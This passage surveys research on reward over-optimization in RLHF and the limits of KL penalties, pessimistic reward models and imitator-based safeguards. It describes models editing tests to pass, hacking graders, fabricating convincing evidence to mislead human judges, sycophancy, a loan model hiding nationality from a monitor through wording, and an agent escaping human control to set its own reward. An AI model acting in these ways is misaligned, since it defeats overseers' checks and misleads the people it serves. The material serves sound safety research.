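Best-of-N can apply the penalty to finished responses, while reinforcement learning can apply it earlier, at the first token where a response departs from the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) borrows this approach from offline reinforcement learning. Its behaviour policy is the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data, so "unfamiliar" correctly means unfamiliar to the reward model.

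An ordinary reward model is a language model whose output layer has been replaced by one that produces a score. Dai and colleagues keep both layers and train them together, so that one network gives a score and also predicts how likely each next token is in the preference data. If that probability is below one in 10,000, the token counts as unsupported, and the algorithm replaces the normal target for the value estimate at that point with −15, which is lower than any score the reward model gives. Supported tokens keep their normal targets. Once the policy learns to avoid unsupported tokens, the −15 target no longer affects the values of supported ones.

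To check that support matters, the researchers collected responses during ordinary reinforcement learning and compared each with one from the original model. In three runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on which was better 72–76% of the time when the responses were supported. When the responses contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58–62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The share of unsupported responses grew as training went on.

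The gold score kept rising under the new method with proxies of three sizes, while most of the alternatives, which included a KL penalty and ensembles of four reward models, overoptimized. Policies trained with the new method could also move further from the reference policy before the gold score declined than policies trained with a KL penalty. This makes sense if the region where the reward model is reliable has a different shape from the region around the reference policy.

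In a separate test, the researchers trained on the original preference data and used GPT-4o as the judge. After 158 training steps, the policy with the value floor won 61.5% of comparisons with the original model. The policy trained on an ensemble's minimum won 51.8%, and the policy with no protection won 46.8%, down from 50.8% halfway through training.

Dai and colleagues prove that, among policies that use only supported tokens, their method converges to the best one as measured by the proxy reward. They acknowledge that the method assumes a well-trained reward model. Prompts unlike those in the preference data are a further problem, since the reward model may be unable to score any response to them reliably.

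The test also checks each token separately, so it can pass a response that is very unusual as a whole. A response in which every token has a probability of 1% would pass, although ordinary text consists mostly of much likelier tokens. Raising the threshold does not fully solve this. Thresholds between one in a million and one in 10,000 worked well, but at one in 1,000 the policy improved more slowly, probably because the test rejected acceptable tokens.

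### Training the reward model to be less certain

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model to give a range for each score, whereas caution and the value floor leave the scores as they are and correct for them afterwards. It sets the width of the ranges by *conformal prediction*, a technique that checks how far predictions miss on held-out examples. GRPO normally treats every score in a group as equally reliable, so one large overestimate can strongly affect an update. The new method gives uncertain scores less weight, and it reduced reward hacking compared with standard GRPO on three preference datasets. Standard conformal guarantees apply only to responses that resemble the held-out examples, but optimization tends to move the policy away from such responses.

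*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) goes further and builds the pessimism into the score. After ordinary training, it fine-tunes the reward model to give a response a high score only if the preference data support one. The paper claims that a policy can then maximize this score without any KL penalty. If this is right, designers would no longer have to penalize all large departures from the reference policy to prevent harmful ones, but the reward model would be the only safeguard.

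The evidence for the method comes mainly from a summarization task. Policies trained on the pessimistic reward won 57.2% of comparisons against policies trained on an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. They won 51.2% against policies trained with direct preference optimization, but the standard error was 1.2 points over two training runs, so the margin is too small to show which method is better.

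## When the reference policy only imitates a trusted one

Quantilizers and policy penalties keep a system close to a reference policy, which protects the designer only if that policy is safe. Designers usually trust the behaviour of people, but the reference policy is a network that predicts that behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to the network's predictions and still do things that the people would never do.

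### Close to the prediction, far from the person

Suppose a nurse writes the example answers for the health assistant and never cites an invented study. An imitator trained on those answers gives an invented citation a probability of 0.5%, because no finite number of honest answers can rule out a dishonest one. The KL divergence of the nurse's behaviour from the imitator's is log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats, so the imitation is nearly perfect by the measure that training minimizes. If the trained policy then copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the nurse is infinite, because it sometimes invents a citation and the nurse never does. Cohen and colleagues use a similar two-outcome example to prove that the first two divergences can be arbitrarily small while the third is infinite.

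This can happen because a KL divergence averages over the behaviour of only one of the two policies. An imitator's training loss averages over what the person does, so putting a little probability on actions the person never takes adds almost nothing to the loss. A KL penalty averages over what the trained policy does, and an optimizer can make that policy concentrate on those actions. By the log(1/p) rule, the penalty for making the invented citation certain is only 5.3 nats.

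More data only slowly increases the KL divergence needed to make an invented citation certain. If a predictor starts with a uniform prior over how often the nurse invents citations and then sees n honest answers, it assigns a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an invented citation in the next answer. A thousand times as many honest answers therefore adds only about 6.9 nats to the required divergence. Even this increase assumes that the new question resembles the old ones.

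### Simple behaviour in a new situation

The main theorem is about situations unlike any in the data. It relies on *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that produces something. A million zeros in a row have a short description, while the results of a million coin flips almost always need about a million bits.

The imitator in the theorem uses *Solomonoff induction*, a method of prediction that considers every program that might be generating the data. A program of n bits starts with a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations start out more probable, and Bayes' rule then adjusts the probabilities as data arrive. No computer can carry this out in full, but Cohen and colleagues use it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

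Suppose this imitator has watched people act for a long time. An agent then takes over, and something happens that has never happened before. The theorem states that some policy earns almost as much reward from then on as the agent thinks possible, while its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the whole rest of the agent's life, is at most

Δ = K(event) + K(reward) + K(target) + d bits

where K is description length and a bit is 0.69 nats. The third term is the length of a number that tells the program how much reward to aim for. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements.

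The proof constructs programs that imitate people until the event and then stop:

1. Take any program that might describe how the people act. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event occurs, then searches for a policy that reaches the target reward and follows it.
2. The second program is at most Δ bits longer, so its starting probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
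3. Both programs made the same predictions until the event, so the data have left that ratio unchanged, however much data there was.
4. The same construction works for every program. At least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total belief is therefore on programs that now start maximizing reward.
5. The imitator must then give any sequence of the maximizer's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the maximizer gives it. The log-ratio is at most Δ bits for a sequence of any length.

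If Δ is 20, the imitator assigns the switch a probability of about one in a million, and the agent's divergence from the imitator is at most 13.9 nats. Suppose the imitator's other hypotheses give each of the maximizer's actions a probability of 10%. The first five actions then add 11.4 nats, and all later actions together add about 2.4, because the imitator soon assigns them a high probability. Without the programs that switch, a thousand such actions would add about 2,300 nats. The agent can also wait for a suitable event. Behaving like the imitator adds no divergence, so the agent still has its whole budget when the event occurs.

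The value of Δ is hard to judge. A reward that adds up points has a short description, but the target term also depends on the probability of the history so far, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the term is hard to interpret. They call d small, but a compact search program might still take a few hundred bits, which would put the bound above a hundred nats. That would be a large budget for a single response but a small one for an agent that takes millions of actions.

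Cohen and colleagues base the claim that a policy with nearly maximal reward is harmful on earlier work on flawed rewards, not on the theorem. They give the example of an agent that can secure maximal reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting the reward itself. If the agent can find such a strategy, only a fairly tight limit on its lifetime divergence would rule the strategy out, even if the people in the data would never behave that way.

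### Why more training data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data can help only by making simple events less likely to be new, so that the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life.

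Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the fact that every time step is new when it arrives, and some time steps have very short descriptions. An agent that has passed step one million still has step one billion ahead of it, and after that step 10¹⁰⁰. Many of these events are extremely far off, so the result has little bearing on an agent that runs for a week. The practical evidence is less exact, but they point out that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets and still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time.

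A different measure of distance would not remove the problem. Limiting the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is worse. The best policy within such a limit raises the probability only of reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference policy is the trusted person. A chi-squared penalty would penalize the switch far more heavily, but it would still measure distance from the imitator, which is zero in the nurse example.

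### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open-weight language model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote the teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward from 0 for negative sentiment to 1 for positive. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. Mixtral was also the reference policy. It was trained on human text, so it imitates people, though not in an explicitly Bayesian way.

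The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per nat but could not find a weight that worked. With a low weight, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and with a higher weight it never started to learn. They therefore gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole episode. At each token, the network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the software blended its proposal with Mixtral's prediction to stay within that amount. Three agents had a budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of those four because it earned much less reward than the others.

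The agents learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to answer with nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty answer as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty exchanges use few tokens, so an agent could collect that half point many times per episode. The agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it in the first few replies to establish the silence, and needed very little to continue. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The agent with 10 nats had too little budget to change the spacing and did not always manage to stay silent, but it still used nearly all of its budget trying.

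GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%, and it rated the 10-nat agent's better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. It also rated the original model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agent in 96% of pairs and than the 10-nat agent in 71%.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference policy does in only one of about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. They did not count such conversations in the training data, so this is a plausible guess.

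The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple, unhuman pattern and keep it there with little penalty, but it does not confirm the whole argument. The theorem relies on nearly optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple in itself, and Cohen and colleagues say they have not verified the step about search. They also consider both Mixtral and their training process too weak to show the full failure. The agent also fell silent in an ordinary conversation, without waiting for an unprecedented event.

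### Total and per-token budgets

The researchers also doubled the episode length to 512 tokens and kept the total budgets the same, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the episode came after the switch. The tighter limit per token therefore did not make the agent look more like Mixtral. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think about the total divergence over an episode and not the divergence per token.

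Common practice makes it easy to rely on the per-token divergence. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward usually arrives at the end of a response, while the penalty is spread across the tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that some systems also divide the divergence by response length. The same switch then looks smaller in a longer response. A limit of 0.05 nats per token would allow a total of 25 nats in a 500-token response and 500 nats in a 10,000-token response.

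Adding up the divergence without dividing by length avoids this, but a brief change still incurs only a small penalty, even if its consequences are large. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) separates a reasoning model's short decisions, such as whether to try again, from the long passages it writes between them. Changing a decision adds a roughly constant amount to the penalty, while changing a passage adds more the longer the passage is. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a case where a model's reward depends only on whether its final answer agrees with the majority of its own samples. The penalty is then smaller if the model changes the few tokens of the answer and leaves the reasoning as it was.

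In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter suggested checking that a response looks normal at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole. A summary of the silent lesson would certainly look odd, but the commenter was unsure whether odd summaries would reliably be improbable, and said someone would have to test it.

### An imitator that asks for help

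As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of reference policy, the pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had developed earlier in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models of the person. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

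Suppose three equally likely models of the nurse remain:

| Response | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correction | 90% | 80% | 90% | 86.7% | 80% |
| Advice to see a doctor | 10% | 20% | 5% | 11.7% | 5% |
| Invented study | 0% | 0% | 5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Ask the nurse | – | – | – | – | 15% |

A policy measured against the average can make its use of the invented study certain for a penalty of 4.1 nats, but measured against the minimum, any chance of using the study makes the penalty infinite. An ordinary imitator excludes only what it knows the nurse would never do, while a pessimistic one also excludes anything it thinks the nurse might never do.

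If the correct model of the nurse is among the plausible ones, the lowest probability that those models give an action can't exceed the nurse's own probability of taking it. A policy therefore diverges from the pessimistic imitator at least as much as it diverges from the nurse, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the nurse.

A parameter α determines which models count as plausible. The imitator keeps a model if the model's probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all more probable ones. The imitator then keeps the correct model forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the correct model's probability before any data arrive. Setting α to a hundredth of w makes this at least 99%. This assumes that the correct model is one of the candidates and that the designer can estimate w. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda have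 no general method for estimating it.

The imitator provably asks for help less often over time, because the expected sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. But the proven limit on that sum is very loose. With ten possible actions, w at 0.001 and α at 0.00001, it is about 2 × 10²⁰. In the paper's simulation, an imitator with about half a million candidate models learned to recommend restaurants in the style of a travel agent, and asked for help in only about 487 of 32,768 steps. The simulated clients would leave if the recommendations stopped fitting their tastes, and none did. However, the proof covers an imitator acting alone, and an optimizer that seeks out unusual situations may need to ask more often.

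For a language model, small disagreements would add up over a response. If the minimums summed to 0.99 at each token, the model would finish fewer than one in a hundred 500-token responses without asking a question.

The approach also limits capability. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow somewhat superhuman performance but not the best possible. A LessWrong commenter on the paper objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that if past rewards are informative about a new situation, past behaviour probably is too. The first answered that one can reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it involves steps no person would have taken.

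### Attempts at a practical version

The pessimistic imitator requires too much computation for realistic models. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set of plausible models with an ensemble, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. The members of reward-model ensembles often make the same mistakes, which is a reason for the same caution.

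*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar rule to whole responses from several existing models. In its strictest form, the algorithm draws a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by the average probability they give it. If it accepts nothing after R attempts, it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe response is then at most R times that of the safest model, even if nobody knows which model is safest or what counts as unsafe.

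The algorithm only needs models that can generate responses and report their probabilities, so it can run today. The difficulty is that even harmless language models may overlap too little. Two of them may give the same long response very different probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues warn that their overlap may shrink exponentially with length. They tested a less strict version on images from three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in each picture. The algorithm never returned a picture with a hidden number in tests on 30 prompts. It declined to return a picture 37% of the time when allowed one attempt, and never when allowed four. This was a small test of hidden messages, with no optimizer searching for a high reward. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the method so that it always answers, partly by identifying unsafe models and excluding them, so its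 safety depends more on identifying them correctly.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) keep the request for help but drop the penalty for departing from an imitator. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible. In a familiar situation, the agent has learned from experience that this outcome is very unlikely. After a simple, unprecedented event, it cannot exclude a future in which every reward is −L. If it gives that future a probability p, its expected reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever its expected reward falls to −1 or below. With L at 999, a probability of 0.2% is enough to trigger the handover.

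Simple new events, which allowed the switch with only a small KL penalty, now cause the agent to stop and defer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the agent never causes a given simple event before a mentor has done so. But L must double for each extra bit in the event's description, and a larger L makes the agent defer more readily. The agent also avoids beneficial new events, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard. Like the pessimistic imitator, this design is theoretical. Nobody can compute it exactly, and the paper reports no experiments.

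### Imitators that are too sure of themselves

Real networks can also have the opposite fault. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied robot controllers whose reference policy was a network trained to copy an expert. For each state, the network predicts an average action and a variance around it. The variance collapsed towards zero in states far from the demonstrations, where it should have grown because the network had little data on what the expert would do.

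A KL penalty becomes enormous when the reference policy's variance is very small. For two normal distributions, the penalty includes the squared distance between their average actions divided by twice the reference policy's variance. If the averages are 0.5 apart, this term is 12.5 nats when the reference policy's standard deviation is 0.1, and 1,250 nats when it is 0.01. The penalty therefore pulls the agent strongly towards the reference policy's predicted action in states where that prediction is poor. In experiments that held the average actions fixed and reduced only the variance, the penalty and its gradients grew extremely large, and the agents learned more slowly or not at all.

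Using a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the demonstrations, solved the problem, while setting a minimum variance or using an ensemble of networks did not. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the researchers gave every reference policy the same average actions and changed only how it estimated the variance. Agents trained with the Gaussian process succeeded nearly 100% of the time, while those trained with the neural-network estimates never exceeded 20%.

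The Gaussian process helps by weakening the penalty in unfamiliar states, which leaves the agent free to explore them. That is useful when the reward can be trusted, and here it can, because the agent earns it only by opening the door. With a flawed proxy, the same freedom lets an optimizer switch to an exploit in a new situation. A pessimistic imitator would be just as uncertain in those states, but it would ask the expert what to do.

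## Exploits inside the familiar distribution

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and the reward model is equally certain about both, a pessimistic method penalises them equally, so the one with the higher proxy reward still scores higher.

Suppose a user asks the health assistant whether a supplement prevents colds, and the reference policy gives one of two replies, each half the time. The careful reply explains that the evidence is weak. Its true reward is 1.0, but the reward model gives it 0.9. The confident reply recommends the supplement. Its true reward is 0.6, but the reward model gives it 1.0. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, training can multiply the odds of the confident reply by e, or about 2.7. This raises its share from 50% to 73% and lowers the average true reward from 0.80 to 0.71. The KL divergence is only 0.11 nats, so the penalty is about 0.01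 points.

The other methods favour the same reply:

| Method | Share of confident reply | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.80 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 55% | 0.78 |
| Chi-squared penalty, weight 0.1 | 63% | 0.75 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.1 | 73% | 0.71 |
| Best-of-4 | 94% | 0.63 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 100% | 0.60 |
| Highest score after an uncertainty penalty | 100% | 0.60 |

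The uncertainty penalty subtracts the same amount from both scores, so it cannot change their order. An ensemble of reward models would not help either if all its members made the same mistake.

A stronger KL penalty reduces the harm, but it would reduce the improvement equally if the confident reply were actually better.

### Errors that raters make consistently

When raters consistently make the same mistake, a reward model can learn to misjudge even common responses, such as by overrating long or flattering ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* traced several such biases to differences between the preferred and rejected responses in the training data. Across the biases it examined, the preference model's choice differed from that of most human judges in 39.4% of evaluations, so reward models may exaggerate raters' mild biases.

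Shapira and colleagues worked out how much a KL-penalized policy amplifies agreement with a user's mistake. Let p be the reference policy's probability of agreeing. The change in that probability is

p(1 − p) · (A − C) / Z

where A is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, C is the same average over the correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. In the supplement example, with the confident reply in the role of agreement, the formula gives the rise of 23 percentage points. If the reference policy gave that reply only 1% of the time, the same scores would raise its share only to 2.7%. For the same modest advantage in score, a familiar exploit therefore gains far more ground than a rare one.

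The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions from factual benchmarks. In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user had challenged the answer. As N grew, best-of-N sampling from an ordinary model made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest. The researchers had instructed a model to write both kinds of response, so the 30–40% figure describes the reward models, not how often an assistant would flatter a user unprompted.

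Raters who like flattery may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, two of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF, often rewarded the more validating response, while the third, Community Alignment, often penalized it. If most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters can be right to prefer agreement, but a reward model can learn from them to favor agreement in general. It would then overrate agreement with false claims even though no rater made an error.

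Persuasive wrong answers are a harder problem, because even a perfect model of the raters' judgments would reward them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two language models of 7 billion parameters. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained the first against two reward models, one fitted to chatbot users' general preferences and one to people's judgments of similar arguments. The second received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

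The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 computing and engineering students to judge the programs, allowing three minutes per answer and ten per program. They paid the judges more for correct judgments. Training the model led the judges to approve more of its outputs but barely changed how many were correct.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before | After |
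|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the first model already fabricated evidence for wrong answers, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. Training made its fabrications more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones could pass every test a judge wrote, although training had never used those tests. The flaw was in the reward, because when Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

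Both models are now old, and judges with more time would surely have caught more errors. But an uncertainty penalty would have had little effect, because the programming reward already predicted human approval about as well as it could. It correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

### Rare cheating that training makes common

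An exploit doesn't have to be common at the start. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task where cheating is easy to measure. A model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file tests it, but the model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The researchers separately check whether the expression solves the original problem, and they don't use that result in training.

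The researchers first trained eight off-the-shelf models on this reward, and only two learned to cheat. They then tried the common practice of fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 16,000 attempts, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, which o4-mini had produced without encouragement, usually when it could not find a solution.

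After fine-tuning, the models rarely cheated. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, several that had previously resisted were exploiting the test. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Others stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

If a model cheats 1.2% of the time, making it always cheat adds 4.4 nats of KL divergence. At a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty is 0.44 points on a task worth at most 1 point. This is enough to deter cheating on problems the model can solve honestly, but not on those it can't. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty is only 0.04 points. The researchers also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples each, varying the share of examples that were cheats. Models trained with 10% or 20% cheats began cheating earlier than those trained with 5%, as expected if more familiar exploits are easier to reach.

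The idealized theory predicts much less cheating than this. Shenfeld and colleagues' argument implies that training should find the always-passing policy closest to its starting point. That policy would keep the original ratio of cheats to honest solutions on each problem. Instead, some models began cheating on problems they had been solving correctly. The most likely explanation is that a network uses the same weights for every problem. Only cheating earns a reward on hard problems, and a habit learned there can spread to problems the model could have solved.

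Qwen2.5-7B also seems to have learned a particular way to cheat from the fine-tuning examples. It nearly always overrode the test, whereas a smaller model that had discovered cheating on its own changed the target number to one it could reach. The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, where it took other forms, such as returning the expected outputs. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that passed by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. A language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

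A stronger KL penalty can suppress such exploits, but it can also remove most of the benefit of training. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model that never hacked its grader before reinforcement learning did so 49.8% of the time afterwards. Raising the weight of the KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of its level before reinforcement learning.

How often a model cheats also depends on its training tasks. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained two models on coding tasks that were deliberately easy to hack, then tested them on problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that passing requires cheating. The models cheated 52% and 13% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 6.4% after the same kind of training on ordinary coding tasks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let a model edit the program that evaluated it, and the model learned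 during training to rewrite the tests without being prompted to.

### Ordinary steps that add up to an exploit

Some exploits consist of several actions that each look normal. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking and define it as hacking in which at least two steps are necessary and none is enough alone. They produced it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings.

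In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for writing valid, correct tests and another for passing them. It learned to write correct but very simple tests, then programs that passed them without solving the task. Simple tests are not unusual, and they do harm only because they later determine the program's reward.

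The second setting was a loan review. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the same finances favourably for some nationalities and doubtfully for others, then decided accordingly. Changing only the nationality on applications changed the model's decisions.

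A rough calculation suggests that a KL penalty would do little here. Suppose the reference policy words half its summaries favourably and accepts half the applications, regardless of nationality. Making the wording depend on nationality adds 0.69 nats, and making the decision depend on the wording adds another 0.69. At a weight of 0.1, the total penalty is 0.14 points. If each correct decision earns one point, the scheme gains up to 0.3 points. If half the applicants have a favoured nationality, half the summaries are still favourable, so someone who checked only the overall proportion would see no change.

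The third setting was a small grid world in which an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent learned to park one block in front of the camera and then score with both blocks. A penalty on occupancy measures might help here, since the reference policy would rarely visit a state with a blocked camera.

Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy that does not measure familiarity at all. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for the sum of all the rewards that follow it. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, chooses it only for

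immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's estimate, made in advance, of how useful the action will be later. The rewards for later steps no longer affect earlier ones, so a simple test earns nothing from the program it lets through. The agent can still plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful.

In the language-model settings, MONA used exactly the same rewards as ordinary training and avoided the multi-step exploits. Its programs earned less observed reward but passed more of the held-out tests. In the loan task, it reached about the best score possible without using nationality. However, the approval must not come from actual outcomes. When the researchers calculated approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the agent learned to pass the nationality to the copy through the tone of its summaries.

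MONA does not prevent single-step exploits, such as a flattering answer or a program that hard-codes the expected outputs. It would also miss good plans that no overseer understands. In 2025, its developers thought it was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring first.

### Why good average accuracy cannot exclude exploits

Testing the reward model on a large sample of ordinary responses doesn't rule out familiar exploits, because the average error can be small even if the model overrates a few responses. If it overrates one response in 10,000 by 1 point and scores all the others correctly, its mean squared error is 0.0001. If every response is equally good, training with a KL weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the overrated response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises its share from 0.01% to 69%.

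That response is rare, so a chi-squared penalty would limit it. But the same average error can come from a response that is common on a rare kind of prompt. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 point about half of the responses to one prompt in 5,000. The mean squared error is again 0.0001, but the exploit is already common on that prompt. Making the model exploit the error every time adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence on that prompt. The damage is limited to such prompts unless the model starts exploiting the error elsewhere, but they may be the prompts where mistakes matter most.

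Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found an error of this kind in Robometer, a reward model that uses camera images and an instruction to estimate whether a robot has succeeded. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Before training against Robometer, the robot policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer seemed accurate, since it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. That figure was only 53.9%, barely better than chance, when the failures were limited to wrong-drawer attempts.

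The overall figure is a weighted average over the kinds of failure. In most failures the robot accomplished little, and Robometer recognized these over 90% of the time. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of failures. Even if Robometer had scored every one of them above every success, its overall figure would still have been about 76%.

Training raised the success rate by 10.2 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. With the simulator's own record of the drawers as the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. On a physical robot, policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, up from 8.3%. A developer watching the success rate would have thought training was going well. The KL divergence would not have revealed the problem either, because these policies ended up about as far from their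 starting point as policies trained on rewards that did not encourage the mistake.

The formula for the KL-penalized policy explains the result. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more frequent exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over the outcomes it can replace. The average reward was 0.61 for wrong-drawer attempts, 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Wrong-drawer attempts therefore became more frequent along with successes, even though they scored slightly lower, and both replaced attempts that accomplished little.

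Accuracy scores for language reward models have a similar weakness. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test set, tended to produce smaller gains in true reward when used to train a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that for almost any two levels of accuracy, a reward model with the higher level can improve true reward much more slowly than one with the lower level. This happens because the slower model gives nearly the same score to everything the initial policy produces. This fault is different from an exploit, but accuracy scores don't show either problem.

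### Does greater capability make it worse?

Researchers often argue that reward hacking grows with capability. Wang and colleagues base the argument on compression. A reward model reduces many human aims to one number, so it gives the same score to behaviours that differ in value, and a more capable policy is better at finding the ones that are easy to produce. This plausibly explains why the problem should grow, but it doesn't measure how fast.

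"More capable" can mean two things here. One is stronger search for high-scoring behaviours among those of a fixed reference policy. There is good evidence that this increases exploitation. In the camera world, the agent did the task properly when it optimized over a short horizon and blocked the camera when it optimized over a longer one. In the sycophancy experiment, a larger N produced more agreement on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher. In the robot experiments, wrong-drawer failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint. Pessimism can at least limit this kind of search by keeping N or the divergence small.

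The other meaning is a wider range of familiar behaviour. Suppose a subtle way of cheating gains 1 point, and a weak reference model would produce it once in a billion responses. At a KL weight of 0.1, the penalty for always cheating this way is 2.1 points, which is more than the cheat gains, so training doesn't favour it. If a stronger reference model produces the same cheat once in a hundred responses, the penalty is only 0.46 points, and training favours the cheat. The KL weight is the same, and the optimizer may be no stronger. But the reference policy now includes more ways of cheating, so penalizing distance from it is a weaker safeguard.

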